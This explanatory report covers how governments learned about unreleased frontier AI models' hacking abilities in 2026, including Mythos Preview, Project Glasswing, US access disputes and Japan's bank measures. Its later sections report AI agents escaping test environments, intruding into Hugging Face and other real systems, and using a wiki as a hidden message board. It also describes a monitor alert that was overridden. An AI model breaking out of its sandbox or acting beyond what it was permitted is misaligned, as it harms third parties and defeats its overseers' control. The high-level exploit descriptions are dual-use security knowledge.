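# How governments learn what unreleased AI models can do in hacking and cyber defence

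## What an unreleased frontier model is, and which agencies deal with it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Companies that build these models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep a new model unreleased for weeks or months after training ends. During that time, the company's own staff or a few chosen partners may work with it every day, but the public cannot use it, and governments depend largely on what the company chooses to show them.

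In the spring of 2026 that interval became a security problem. Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit flaws in software that whole countries rely on. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, describes this as the software behind banking systems, medical records and power grids. Anthropic's staff had by then been using the model for six weeks. Three weeks after the announcement, only some US agencies had it, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government and critical infrastructure such as power, water and hospitals, did not.

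### From training to release

Anthropic described the development and first use of Mythos Preview in a system card, the technical report that a developer publishes about a new model. Anthropic saved copies of the model during training and kept a "helpful only" version without safeguards, which shows what the model can do when it does not refuse. Early results suggested that the model would be unusually strong, so the company spent 24 hours reviewing whether it might damage internal systems before letting staff use it widely. It had not taken this precaution with any earlier model. Internal use began on 24 February.

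Anthropic also gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for hacking ability and other dangers. Some partner companies had it for several weeks before the announcement. On 7 April Anthropic named eleven partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive use of the model, and said that more than 40 other organisations also had access. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. On 9 June, fifteen weeks after its staff started work with Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, describes Fable 5 as a model of the same class with safeguards against misuse.

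Outsiders see nothing of a model while it is in training. While it is in internal use, a government sees it only if the developer invites its testers in. Once partners have it, knowledge of the model spreads, sometimes in ways the developer did not plan. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin for public bodies in the state, cites a Reuters report that unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems. After public release, anybody can try the model, but with its safeguards on. Government testers may already have seen more, because developers frequently give the US testing institute versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

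A model can also do harm outside the company before it is released. In July 2026 OpenAI gave an agent, a model equipped to act on its own with software tools, a series of hacking exercises. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It used a previously unknown flaw to get out of its test environment, reached the internet and ran unauthorised code on the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where it had inferred the answers might be. As Crisanto and colleagues point out, OpenAI had relaxed the usual safeguards and supplied a great deal of computing power, so the episode is a poor guide to products on sale. It is still good evidence that governments have reason to take an interest in models before release.

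### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. Mythos Preview found one in OpenBSD, an operating system that has a reputation for security and is used in firewalls. When two computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver can report which stretches of data have arrived, so that the sender resends only what is missing. OpenBSD's code checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible but did not check the start. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker sends a start value roughly two billion away from any real one. The arithmetic overflows, and the system treats the number as both below one limit and above a higher one. It then tries to write to a memory location that does not exist, and crashes.

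The flaw was 27 years old. Until Anthropic reported it, it was a zero-day, meaning that the software's makers did not know about it and so had no patch, or corrected code, to fix it. An exploit is the working code or procedure that takes advantage of a flaw, in this case a handful of specially built messages that crash the machine remotely. The search that found the flaw took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

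Many vulnerabilities never yield a useful exploit. In FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to play video, the model found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The flaw lets an attacker write a few stray bytes into memory, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

### Why time decides who gains

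Attackers and defenders both begin by reading the code, looking for a mistake and triggering it to prove that it is real. According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview's hacking ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unaided, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. Anthropic did not train it specifically to hack. A developer can add safeguards that block dangerous requests, but the underlying skill is the same for attack and defence.

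Once a flaw is discovered, the defender has to write a patch, publish it and get it onto every machine, while the attacker needs only one machine that lacks it. Publishing the patch also helps the attacker, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Security researchers call a flaw with a published patch an N-day, and they call the time before a machine receives the patch the patch gap. Comparing versions used to be slow, specialist work, according to *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), which gives the WannaCry attack of 2017 as an example. That attack came 59 days after the patch that would have stopped it.

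Researchers at Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser. It built working exploits for eight of the flaws, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. The median fix had been public in Mozilla's source code for 19 days before the corrected browser reached users. The model also produced eight exploits from 21 Windows patches, without access to the source code. Each gave an ordinary user full control of the machine and cost about $2,000 to produce. Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of their devices.

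The developer was testing its own product on one step of an attack, writing the exploit. A real intruder must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, and the Firefox exploits ran against the browser's JavaScript engine in isolation. Still, writing exploits used to take longer because few people had the expertise, and defenders had come to count on that delay.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain most in the long run. They compare the new models to fuzzers, tools that feed a program large amounts of random input until it fails. Attackers used fuzzers too, yet fuzzing is now a mainstay of open-source security. The comparison is persuasive for a browser that updates itself every week or so, but much less so for medical devices and industrial control systems, which, as Xiao and colleagues note, often wait for fixed maintenance windows. Even ordinary organisations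 are slow to fix flaws. Crisanto and colleagues cite figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA classes as critical, down from 38% a year earlier.

Holding a model back gives defenders only a short head start. In July 2026 the UK's testing institute estimated that the leading open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months.

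### The public bodies and what they need to know

Testing institutes measure what models can do. The US institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified evaluations. By 5 May 2026 it had completed more than 40, some on models not yet released. NIST has since renamed it, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows, though news items there still use the old initials. The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. Testing institutes need the model itself, and time to work with it, to find out how much it can do when skilled people try hard to draw out its abilities.

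The US National Security Agency (NSA) both evaluates these models and wants to use them. It gathers signals intelligence and protects national security systems, so it has an interest in both their offensive and defensive uses. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cites New York Times reporting that the agency has used Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model identifies weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

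Cyber-defence agencies such as CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advise the people who run networks. They need to know which products have flaws, how many patches are coming and how quickly operators must install them, so a benchmark score is of limited use to them. California's bulletin of 28 April shows what an agency can offer when it has only published sources. It warned that public bodies would have less time to decide and to patch, and it advised them to enforce multi-factor authentication, change default passwords, patch critical flaws faster and divide up their networks. The advice was sensible, but most of it would have applied a year earlier, and the bulletin gave the date of Anthropic's announcement as a week later than it was.

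Financial supervisors, including central banks, focus on how the model could affect the institutions they oversee. They consider whether banks can patch in time and keep making payments after a successful attack, and how many would fail together because they share a cloud or software supplier. Crisanto and colleagues add the risk of depending on AI developers, since a decision by one company or government can cut off users in many countries. So far, the authorities they reviewed have mostly told firms to carry out existing cyber rules faster.

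Regulators with legal powers over AI, such as the European Commission's AI Office, must decide whether a developer has met its duties, and the developer's own account is weak evidence of that. The Commission plans to set up an evaluation capacity covering cyber security in 2027.

### Briefing, use, testing and power

Officials tend to use "access" to describe quite different arrangements. In August 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said his agency wanted access to all the models. Defense One pointed out that this could mean using a model through a company's service, running a copy inside a government environment, or receiving it for security testing.

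An agency that receives a briefing learns what the developer has measured and is willing to share. Officials can ask questions in the briefing, but they cannot check the answers there. Anthropic said on 7 April that it had been discussing Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, as MeriTalk also reported.

An organisation that uses a model in its own work learns a lot about how the model performs on those tasks but rather little about its limits. On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, although the Defense Department, which oversees the agency, was calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Most other organisations with access were scanning their own systems for flaws. Users can also lose access abruptly, as parts of the NSA temporarily did with the later model Mythos 5 during an export-control dispute between Anthropic and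 the administration.

Testing means setting a model fixed tasks under controlled conditions, so that its results can be compared with those of other models. An agency can test a model without having the authority to stop its release. CAISI, for example, cannot block a release on its own, even if it finds the model alarming, because its agreements with developers are voluntary.

Power over release is the ability to delay a model, restrict who gets it or withdraw it. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" because of their hacking ability. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers cannot opt out of that decision but may decline to hand over the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an arrangement that stops short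 of licensing. In practice, the government has gone further than the order. It used export controls against Anthropic's models in June, and in July CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration was deciding which companies could have the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases, but the title of an article by Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the system "de facto" licensing.

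### Main events, April to November 2026

The release dates up to 1 July are those that Crisanto and colleagues give.

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.
- 19 April: Axios reports that the NSA is using the model.
- 28 April: Axios reports that the NSA and CAISI have the model and CISA does not.
- 5 May: CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
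- 7 May: OpenAI offers GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected defenders.
- 2 June: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409; Anthropic extends Glasswing to about 150 more organisations.
- 5 June: The president directs national security agencies to adopt the most advanced models.
- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected users.
- 12 June: A US export-control directive leads Anthropic to suspend access to both models.
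- 26 June: OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners.
- 1 July: The US government lifts the export control.
- July: OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 publicly; an OpenAI test agent breaks into Hugging Face's systems.
- Mid-July: The White House launches a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds.
- August: The White House completes its voluntary testing framework.
- 10 September: The framework is still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
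- 6 October: Anthropic opens three tiers of access to its cyber abilities for security professionals.
- 13 October: Conner writes that it remains unclear which models the framework covers.
- By 24 November: NIST lists CAISI under its new name.

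## How governments learned what Claude Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic published the first full account of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. By then the company had told some US officials about the model, and government testers had worked with it. Other departments, including those responsible for the electric grid and the financial system, were still seeking access more than a week later.

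### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic claimed that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks of work with the model, the company had turned up thousands of zero-days, and it rated many of these as critical. All the major operating systems and web browsers had some. The model had found nearly all of them without human guidance. In the Linux kernel, the core software of most of the world's servers, it had combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

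Outsiders could check only a small part of this. Anthropic described three flaws that the software's maintainers had already patched. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a written description of the flaw. Once Anthropic releases the description, anybody can recompute the code to confirm that the company has not altered the text. Until then, the code hides the flaw's location from attackers, but also from the agencies that defend networks. According to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026), 99% of the flaws had no patch at that point. An official could conclude from the announcement that there were a great many flaws, but could not confirm the number or tell which systems to worry about.

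Anthropic named eleven partners in Project Glasswing. Nine were technology companies: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic did not name the 40 or so other organisations, but said they build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

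No power company, water utility or hospital was on the named list. According to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*, firms that specialise in securing such operators also appeared to have little presence, and some were already asking to join. Starting with the companies whose software everyone else runs left the operators, and the agencies that advise them, to hear about the model second-hand. There is a case for that order, though, since one patch from Microsoft protects many hospitals.

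Later results made the claim of "thousands" more believable. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June. The figure still comes from the company, but it is based on work by dozens of organisations examining their own code.

### Who in government knew, and when

The first public sign of the model was a draft blog post that leaked from a misconfigured publishing system at Anthropic. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the draft's prediction of a wave of models able to exploit flaws far faster than defenders could respond. LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview Powers Project Glasswing Cybersecurity Consortium* (2026), which draws on reporting by Wired, dates the leak to March. Any official who followed the technology press could therefore have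 known before April that Anthropic thought it had built a dangerous model.

Some officials had better information. On 7 April Anthropic described its discussions with the US government about the model's hacking abilities as "ongoing", so they must have begun earlier. The following week a company official told Axios that Anthropic had briefed CISA and NIST. In remarks that Cyber Daily published on 16 April, Jack Clark, the co-founder who runs Anthropic's policy work, confirmed that the company had talked to the Trump administration about Mythos. He thought the government had to know about such models and promised to discuss the next ones with it too.

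None of these statements gives the date of a briefing or the rank of the people who attended. All of them come from Anthropic, which was then suing the Defense Department for designating it a supply-chain risk and had good reason to look cooperative. CISA declined to comment to Axios, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy at the White House, did not reply. But nobody in government seems to have denied the account, and it fits with the testing by government organisations that Anthropic had arranged before the announcement.

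The UK's AISI had published test results by 14 April. Later that month, Axios reported in *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* that CAISI had also been testing the model. It is unclear when CAISI or the NSA began working with it.

At the White House, most of the visible activity came after the announcement. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, led the response. On 16 April, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that civilian departments, including Energy and Treasury, wanted the model so they could work out where companies and local governments were vulnerable and help them prepare. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attended a meeting at the White House the next day (Fortune, 2026; Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access*, 2026). The White House called the meeting "productive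 and constructive" and was still seeking wider access to the model.

Congress learned about the model in stages. Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, responded to the announcement by praising the companies for sharing information, according to MeriTalk. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that on 23 April, Anthropic and OpenAI gave a House committee's staff separate classified briefings on what the new models meant for the security of critical infrastructure. Anthropic said it regularly briefs congressional staff, so some of them may have known more, and sooner, than this date suggests.

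### Briefings, tests, partners, reports and leaks

A developer's briefing can reach a government before any other source of information, because the developer is the first to know what its model can do. The developer can also use a briefing to discuss flaws that would be unsafe to publish. But the developer decides whether to brief a government, which office to contact and what to leave out, and what happens next depends on the officials it briefs.

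US officials were badly placed to act in April. Several of Axios' sources would not discuss Mythos because of the litigation with Anthropic. CISA, which would normally have led the work with utilities, had lost more than a third of its staff, and the nominee to run it had been waiting over a year for Senate approval. Jake Braun, a former deputy cyber director at the White House, told Axios that meetings with companies are usually a waste of time unless there are staff to turn the results into policy and ask operators what would happen in practice.

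A test by a public institute gives officials a measurement that the developer did not make. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview did better than earlier models but could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Knowing about that limit, which Anthropic's announcement does not mention, helps officials decide how alarmed to be. Either side can propose a test, but the developer has to provide the model before it can take place. AISI's findings became public a week after the announcement, though ministers in London may have had them sooner.

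Tests are of little use to a bank or a water company if the results stay inside the institute. In June, Cairncross and other officials directed CAISI to stop publishing its assessments until the government had put the president's new executive order into effect, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). That account needs some caution because it says CAISI published more than 40 evaluations, whereas NIST's figure of 40 was for evaluations completed. If the direction was as described, the government cut off one of the few independent sources of information that utilities and state governments had.

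Partner companies get the most practical information, because they run the model on their own code and find out which of their products are flawed. They can know this weeks before an announcement, as many Glasswing partners did, but the government hears about it only if a partner passes it on. Anthropic asked partners to share information with one another where they could, and it promised a public report within 90 days, by early July. The announcement did not require anyone to inform a regulator. A company also has a reason to keep quiet about a flaw in its product until the patch is ready. One result was that JPMorganChase had the model while the Treasury was still asking for it.

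A published report such as a system card reaches every government at once, including those that no developer would think to brief. But it is the slowest thing a developer produces, and the developer chooses what goes in it. Even careful reports can contain mistakes. Anthropic revised the Mythos Preview card after publication to note that one item came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and to update an outside research group's findings.

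Leaks and press reports can reach governments early or late. The March leak gave them some warning before the announcement. But when a small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day of the announcement, the public learned of it only when Bloomberg reported it on 21 April. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays a source's claim that the group had used the model regularly, though not for hacking. For those two weeks, officials not in touch with Anthropic would have assumed that only vetted organisations had the model. Such reports also tend to give one striking detail and very little context, and their sources have their own reasons for talking.

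### Whether the model came as a surprise

Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* says Mythos was the first AI model to "trigger panic" in Washington. But the Commerce Department and CISA had received briefings on the model's abilities. If Anthropic's account is right, at least some officials knew about those abilities before the public did, so they were not taken by surprise.

It fits the Treasury and the Energy Department better. There is no public sign that Anthropic briefed either of them before 7 April, and both were trying to get the model afterwards. Finance officials called emergency meetings with banks only after the announcement. Either the people Anthropic had briefed did not pass the news on, or they did and their superiors waited until it was in the newspapers. I find the first explanation more plausible, because the government's cyber agency was shrinking and its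 defence department had blacklisted the company, but nobody has published the memos that would settle it.

Signs of the trend had been public for years. AISI had tracked hacking ability since 2023 and had to keep building harder tests as models improved. It began with questions in a chat window, then moved to capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must retrieve a hidden piece of text from a vulnerable system, and later to simulated attacks with many steps. In its evaluation, which OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reproduces, AISI rated Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Clark similarly told a conference in mid-April that Mythos was ahead of the curve but not a "special model", according to Fortune.

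Anthropic's announcement, by contrast, described a "leap" in cyber skills and stressed the gap between Mythos Preview and the company's next-best model. Both descriptions can be true, since a large improvement can still be part of a longer upward trend. By early May, Axios was reporting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos' capabilities. Because a rival caught up within about a month, the ability probably owes more to general progress than to one company's discovery. A government that had followed AISI's work could have expected a model like this one, but could not have known which company would build it or in which month.

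The US government had also given up a regular way to learn what new models could do. President Biden's executive order on AI had asked developers to carry out safety evaluations and report on models with possible military uses, but President Trump rescinded it on his first day in office. Anthropic briefed officials anyway, so they might not have learned any sooner under the order. However, the order would have given such reports an expected time and a known recipient, which the briefings of spring 2026 seem to have lacked.

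### The Five Eyes forecast

On 23 June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI models able to launch major cyberattacks and overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses were months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*).

Regan's summary doesn't link the forecast to any particular test, model or incident, so readers have to infer its basis. The agencies could draw on AISI's published tests, the 10,000 flaws that Glasswing's partners had found, and the experience of the NSA, a member of the alliance that had been using Mythos Preview since at least April. They may also have had secret reports on what attackers were doing. The warning was therefore partly an extrapolation from existing models, which makes it more credible than a guess about distant technology.

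The agencies' prediction is hard to check, however, because "months" could mean two or eleven, and an attack that overwhelms one company's defences may fail against another's. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's test agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, which supports the agencies' view of what models could do. But Hugging Face detected the intrusion and contained it within days, so its defences were not overwhelmed.

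### When AI agents broke into real systems

According to a Reuters reconstruction carried in CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, OpenAI's agent tried to leave its test environment around 9 July, and the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company said that it did not know which model was behind the attack and that it had informed law enforcement.

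OpenAI's staff found the traces in their own logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, according to Reuters' sources, and the two companies spoke around 20 July. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) gives a more flattering account, in which its security team discovered the unusual activity internally. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that Reuters' report contained several inaccuracies but did not name them. Both accounts could be true, because the team could have found the activity in its logs after reading Hugging Face's blog post.

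The authorities thus heard first from the victim, which could report the break-in but not whose model had carried it out. OpenAI's statement and its later updates describe work with Hugging Face, outside researchers and a security company, but mention no report to a government. On 23 July The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had notified federal agencies, and the FBI declined to comment. The same day, a White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed (*Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, 2026). It is unclear whether this happened before or after the public disclosure. A notice from Australia's cyber agency on 24 July described the episode as testing by OpenAI (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

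OpenAI had missed earlier chances to raise the alarm. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before 27 June. That day, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI made this public in a technical report in late August.

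The disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 test runs. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reported that two of the three organisations had not noticed. In August, while preparing material for an outside investigation, Anthropic found a fourth case that its first review had missed. It dated from January 2026, three months before the Mythos announcement.

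| When it happened | Models involved | Release status | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Unreleased version | After Anthropic found it in August |
| April to July 2026 (three cases) | Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Anthropic did not intend the research model for general release; Mythos 5 went to selected users on 9 June | 30 July |
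| 11 to 13 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype | OpenAI never intended to release the prototype; GPT-5.6 went to trusted partners on 26 June | 16 July for the break-in, 21 July for OpenAI's role |
| Reported on 4 August 2026 | Mythos 5, in a test by AISI | With selected users from 9 June | 4 August |

The dates for Anthropic's three cases come from OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents. The dates are too imprecise to show whether Mythos 5 was still unreleased when its incident happened. A second entry, OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), adds Meta to the companies whose models reached outside systems during tests.

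Two of the models in the table were research systems that their developers never planned to sell, so a government that examines only models on their way to release would not have seen them. In the January case, Anthropic's files contained evidence throughout the spring that an AI model could break into real systems during a test, but the company did not know the evidence was there while it was briefing officials on Mythos Preview.

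Governments can learn of an incident much faster when a public body such as AISI runs the test. As Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. AISI reported the incident itself and did not have to wait for a company to search its logs.

In Washington, legislators were still asking for basic facts weeks later. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), House members gave OpenAI until 24 August to explain when the agent had reached the internet and when the company had first learned of the break-in. On 7 September Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about agents that were using the wiki as a message board. Two days later Senator Richard Blumenthal, citing press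 reports, demanded answers from the company's chief executive (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, 2026). Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, links to a Reuters report of 29 September in which OpenAI acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government systems.

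## What the emergency task forces did

Finance officials were among the first to act on Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026, the day of the announcement, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met the heads of some of the country's largest banks. The Bank of Canada met Canadian lenders three days later, and Japan's financial regulator called in its biggest banks on 24 April. The Fed and the Japanese authorities did not have the model, so they had to rely on other people's accounts of it when advising banks.

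### Why finance moved first

Satsuki Katayama, Japan's minister for finance and financial services, argued on 24 April that an attack on the financial system could quickly disturb markets and shake public confidence, because banks are closely connected and process transactions in real time. Attacks on manufacturers and logistics companies can be serious, she said, but they have not made people doubt the financial system. Her remarks are in the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026).

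American banks were particularly worried about an outage that would leave them unable to send money. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that this fear helped bring the matter to the attention of the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

Finance officials also had the means to act quickly. Finance ministers and central bank governors already meet through the G7, the G20 and the International Monetary Fund. At a Financial Services Agency press conference on 22 April, Katayama said the chair of the Eurogroup, where euro-area finance ministers meet, had told her of his strong concerns. Supervisors deal with the banks all the time, and US rules already make banks hold some capital against losses from cyberattacks.

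On 29 May a reporter asked Katayama how lessons from the banks would reach power companies and hospitals. She expected technology suppliers to carry the lessons from one large bank to another, but could not say whether that would work in other sectors, which may lack the same relationships of trust, according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript.

### Japan's two meetings

The Financial Services Agency (FSA), which supervises Japan's banks, insurers and securities firms, called the meeting of 24 April. Katayama met the governor of the Bank of Japan, a representative of the National Cybersecurity Office, and executives from the Tokyo Stock Exchange and the three "megabanks", MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho. Each megabank sent its head and its chief cybersecurity officer.

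The participants at the meeting had little evidence to discuss. The megabanks said they were collecting all the information they could, but that no bank could work out the threat alone. Katayama assumed that a much stronger attacker would cause prolonged disruption, but admitted that nobody yet knew where or how. The participants agreed to set up a working group. Katayama called it a Japanese version of Project Glasswing, although the Japanese banks, unlike Glasswing's members, did not have the model.

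The working group met on 14 May, 37 days after Anthropic's announcement. Okasaka reported for Reuters that it comprised 36 entities and had a chair from Mizuho Financial Group. The Financial Services Agency (FSA) lists the members in *Working Group under the “Public-Private Coordination Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures”* (2026). They include the megabanks, two online and convenience-store banks, the stock exchange's parent company, twelve technology companies, and associations that represent regional banks, credit cooperatives, insurers and securities dealers. The Japan AI Safety Institute, the finance ministry, the central bank and the cybersecurity office also took part, and the FSA was the secretariat.

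The members included Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary, OpenAI and three Glasswing partners: Google and the Japanese arms of Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. Some participants may therefore have known a good deal about Mythos Preview. The Financial Services Agency (FSA) keeps the discussions secret for security reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how much these companies shared. Katayama also hoped to learn from the US government. After meeting Bessent in Tokyo on 12 May, she told reporters that the two governments were moving towards an arrangement for the US to share what it had learned from the developers, according to the FSA's record.

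### Japan's nine measures

On 22 May, eight days after the working group met, the Financial Services Agency (FSA) and the Bank of Japan sent financial firms a set of measures that the group had drawn up. Four senior FSA officials and an executive director of the central bank signed the Japanese original. The English version, the FSA's *Request Regarding “Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions”* (2026), followed on 15 June. The FSA gave firms about a month as a general guideline.

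The FSA expected AI to uncover many flaws in a short time, followed by a rush of patches. It cited AISI's test of Mythos Preview and concluded that nobody had yet established whether frontier AI could break into well-defended systems. It therefore told firms to carry out the basic precautions in its existing guidelines faster and more thoroughly.

Under the first measure, the FSA wants chief executives to treat the threat as a problem for the whole company, find the money and staff to address it, and involve the heads of technology and security directly.

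Each firm then has to choose which services and systems to protect first, because it cannot expand its technology department quickly. The FSA suggests starting with systems that support critical services and can be reached from the internet, such as online banking. The firm should check these systems' software and network connections so that staff can tell immediately whether a new flaw affects them. It should also install overdue patches, close unneeded network ports, remove surplus administrator accounts and replace products their makers no longer support.

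Two measures concern the people who will install the patches. Firms should move staff from other technology teams if necessary and make sure they have enough people to sort urgent flaws from minor ones. Many Japanese firms pay outside suppliers to maintain their systems, so the FSA asks them to check that their contracts cover patching, including at night and on holidays. Firms should also ask whether the supplier could handle many clients needing patches at once, and decide in advance what to postpone if it could not.

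A single bank can do little about that last problem, because it does not control what other clients will demand. The working group was better placed to deal with it, since suppliers such as NTT Data, Fujitsu and Hitachi were members alongside the banks. Including the suppliers was probably the most useful thing about the group's membership, and its value did not depend on having the model.

The sixth measure covers the order in which firms fix flaws. Firms have traditionally set this order by each flaw's severity, scored from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, and by whether exploit code exists. The FSA warns that attackers increasingly use flaws with low scores, and that exploit code may appear immediately after a patch. It asks each firm to judge how a flaw would affect its own services and how likely an attack is.

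It also asks firms to consider testing patches less before installing them. This is the riskiest advice in the document, because a faulty patch can stop a bank's services even without an attack. In a later measure, the FSA tells executives to expect more system failures if they shorten testing.

When a firm cannot patch a flaw quickly, the FSA recommends temporary protection such as a "virtual patch", a filter that blocks attempts to exploit the flaw over the network. The filter protects only the network path it sits on, and attackers may find variations of the attack that it misses. The FSA also recommends dividing up networks, requiring a second form of identification for administrator accounts, and using software that detects suspicious activity on individual machines.

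The eighth measure is to prepare for attacks that succeed. Firms should plan for the loss of their most important systems and decide beforehand when they would shut one down themselves. They should check their emergency contacts, business continuity plans and procedures for dealing with customers. They should also be ready to stop using a supplier's product if somebody finds a critical flaw in it. The last measure is to exchange information through industry groups, in particular Financials ISAC Japan, which shares cyber threat intelligence among financial companies.

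A firm could do all of this without Mythos Preview. Katayama said on 29 May, a week after the request went out, that OpenAI was giving some Japanese institutions GPT-5.5-Cyber and that Japan had not had access to frontier AI until then. The three megabanks appear to have obtained Mythos by 11 June, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Financial Firms to Join NEC-Anthropic AI Collaboration* (2026).

Setting priorities seems to have been hard. The FSA asked Japanese firms to decide the order in which to fix their systems. Six weeks later, in an interview for Jiji Press' *Japan’s Katayama Says G7 to Discuss AI Defense Standards* (2026), published on 2 July, Katayama said that financial institutions needed to decide this order and that the G7 would discuss criteria.

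### The Treasury and Federal Reserve meeting

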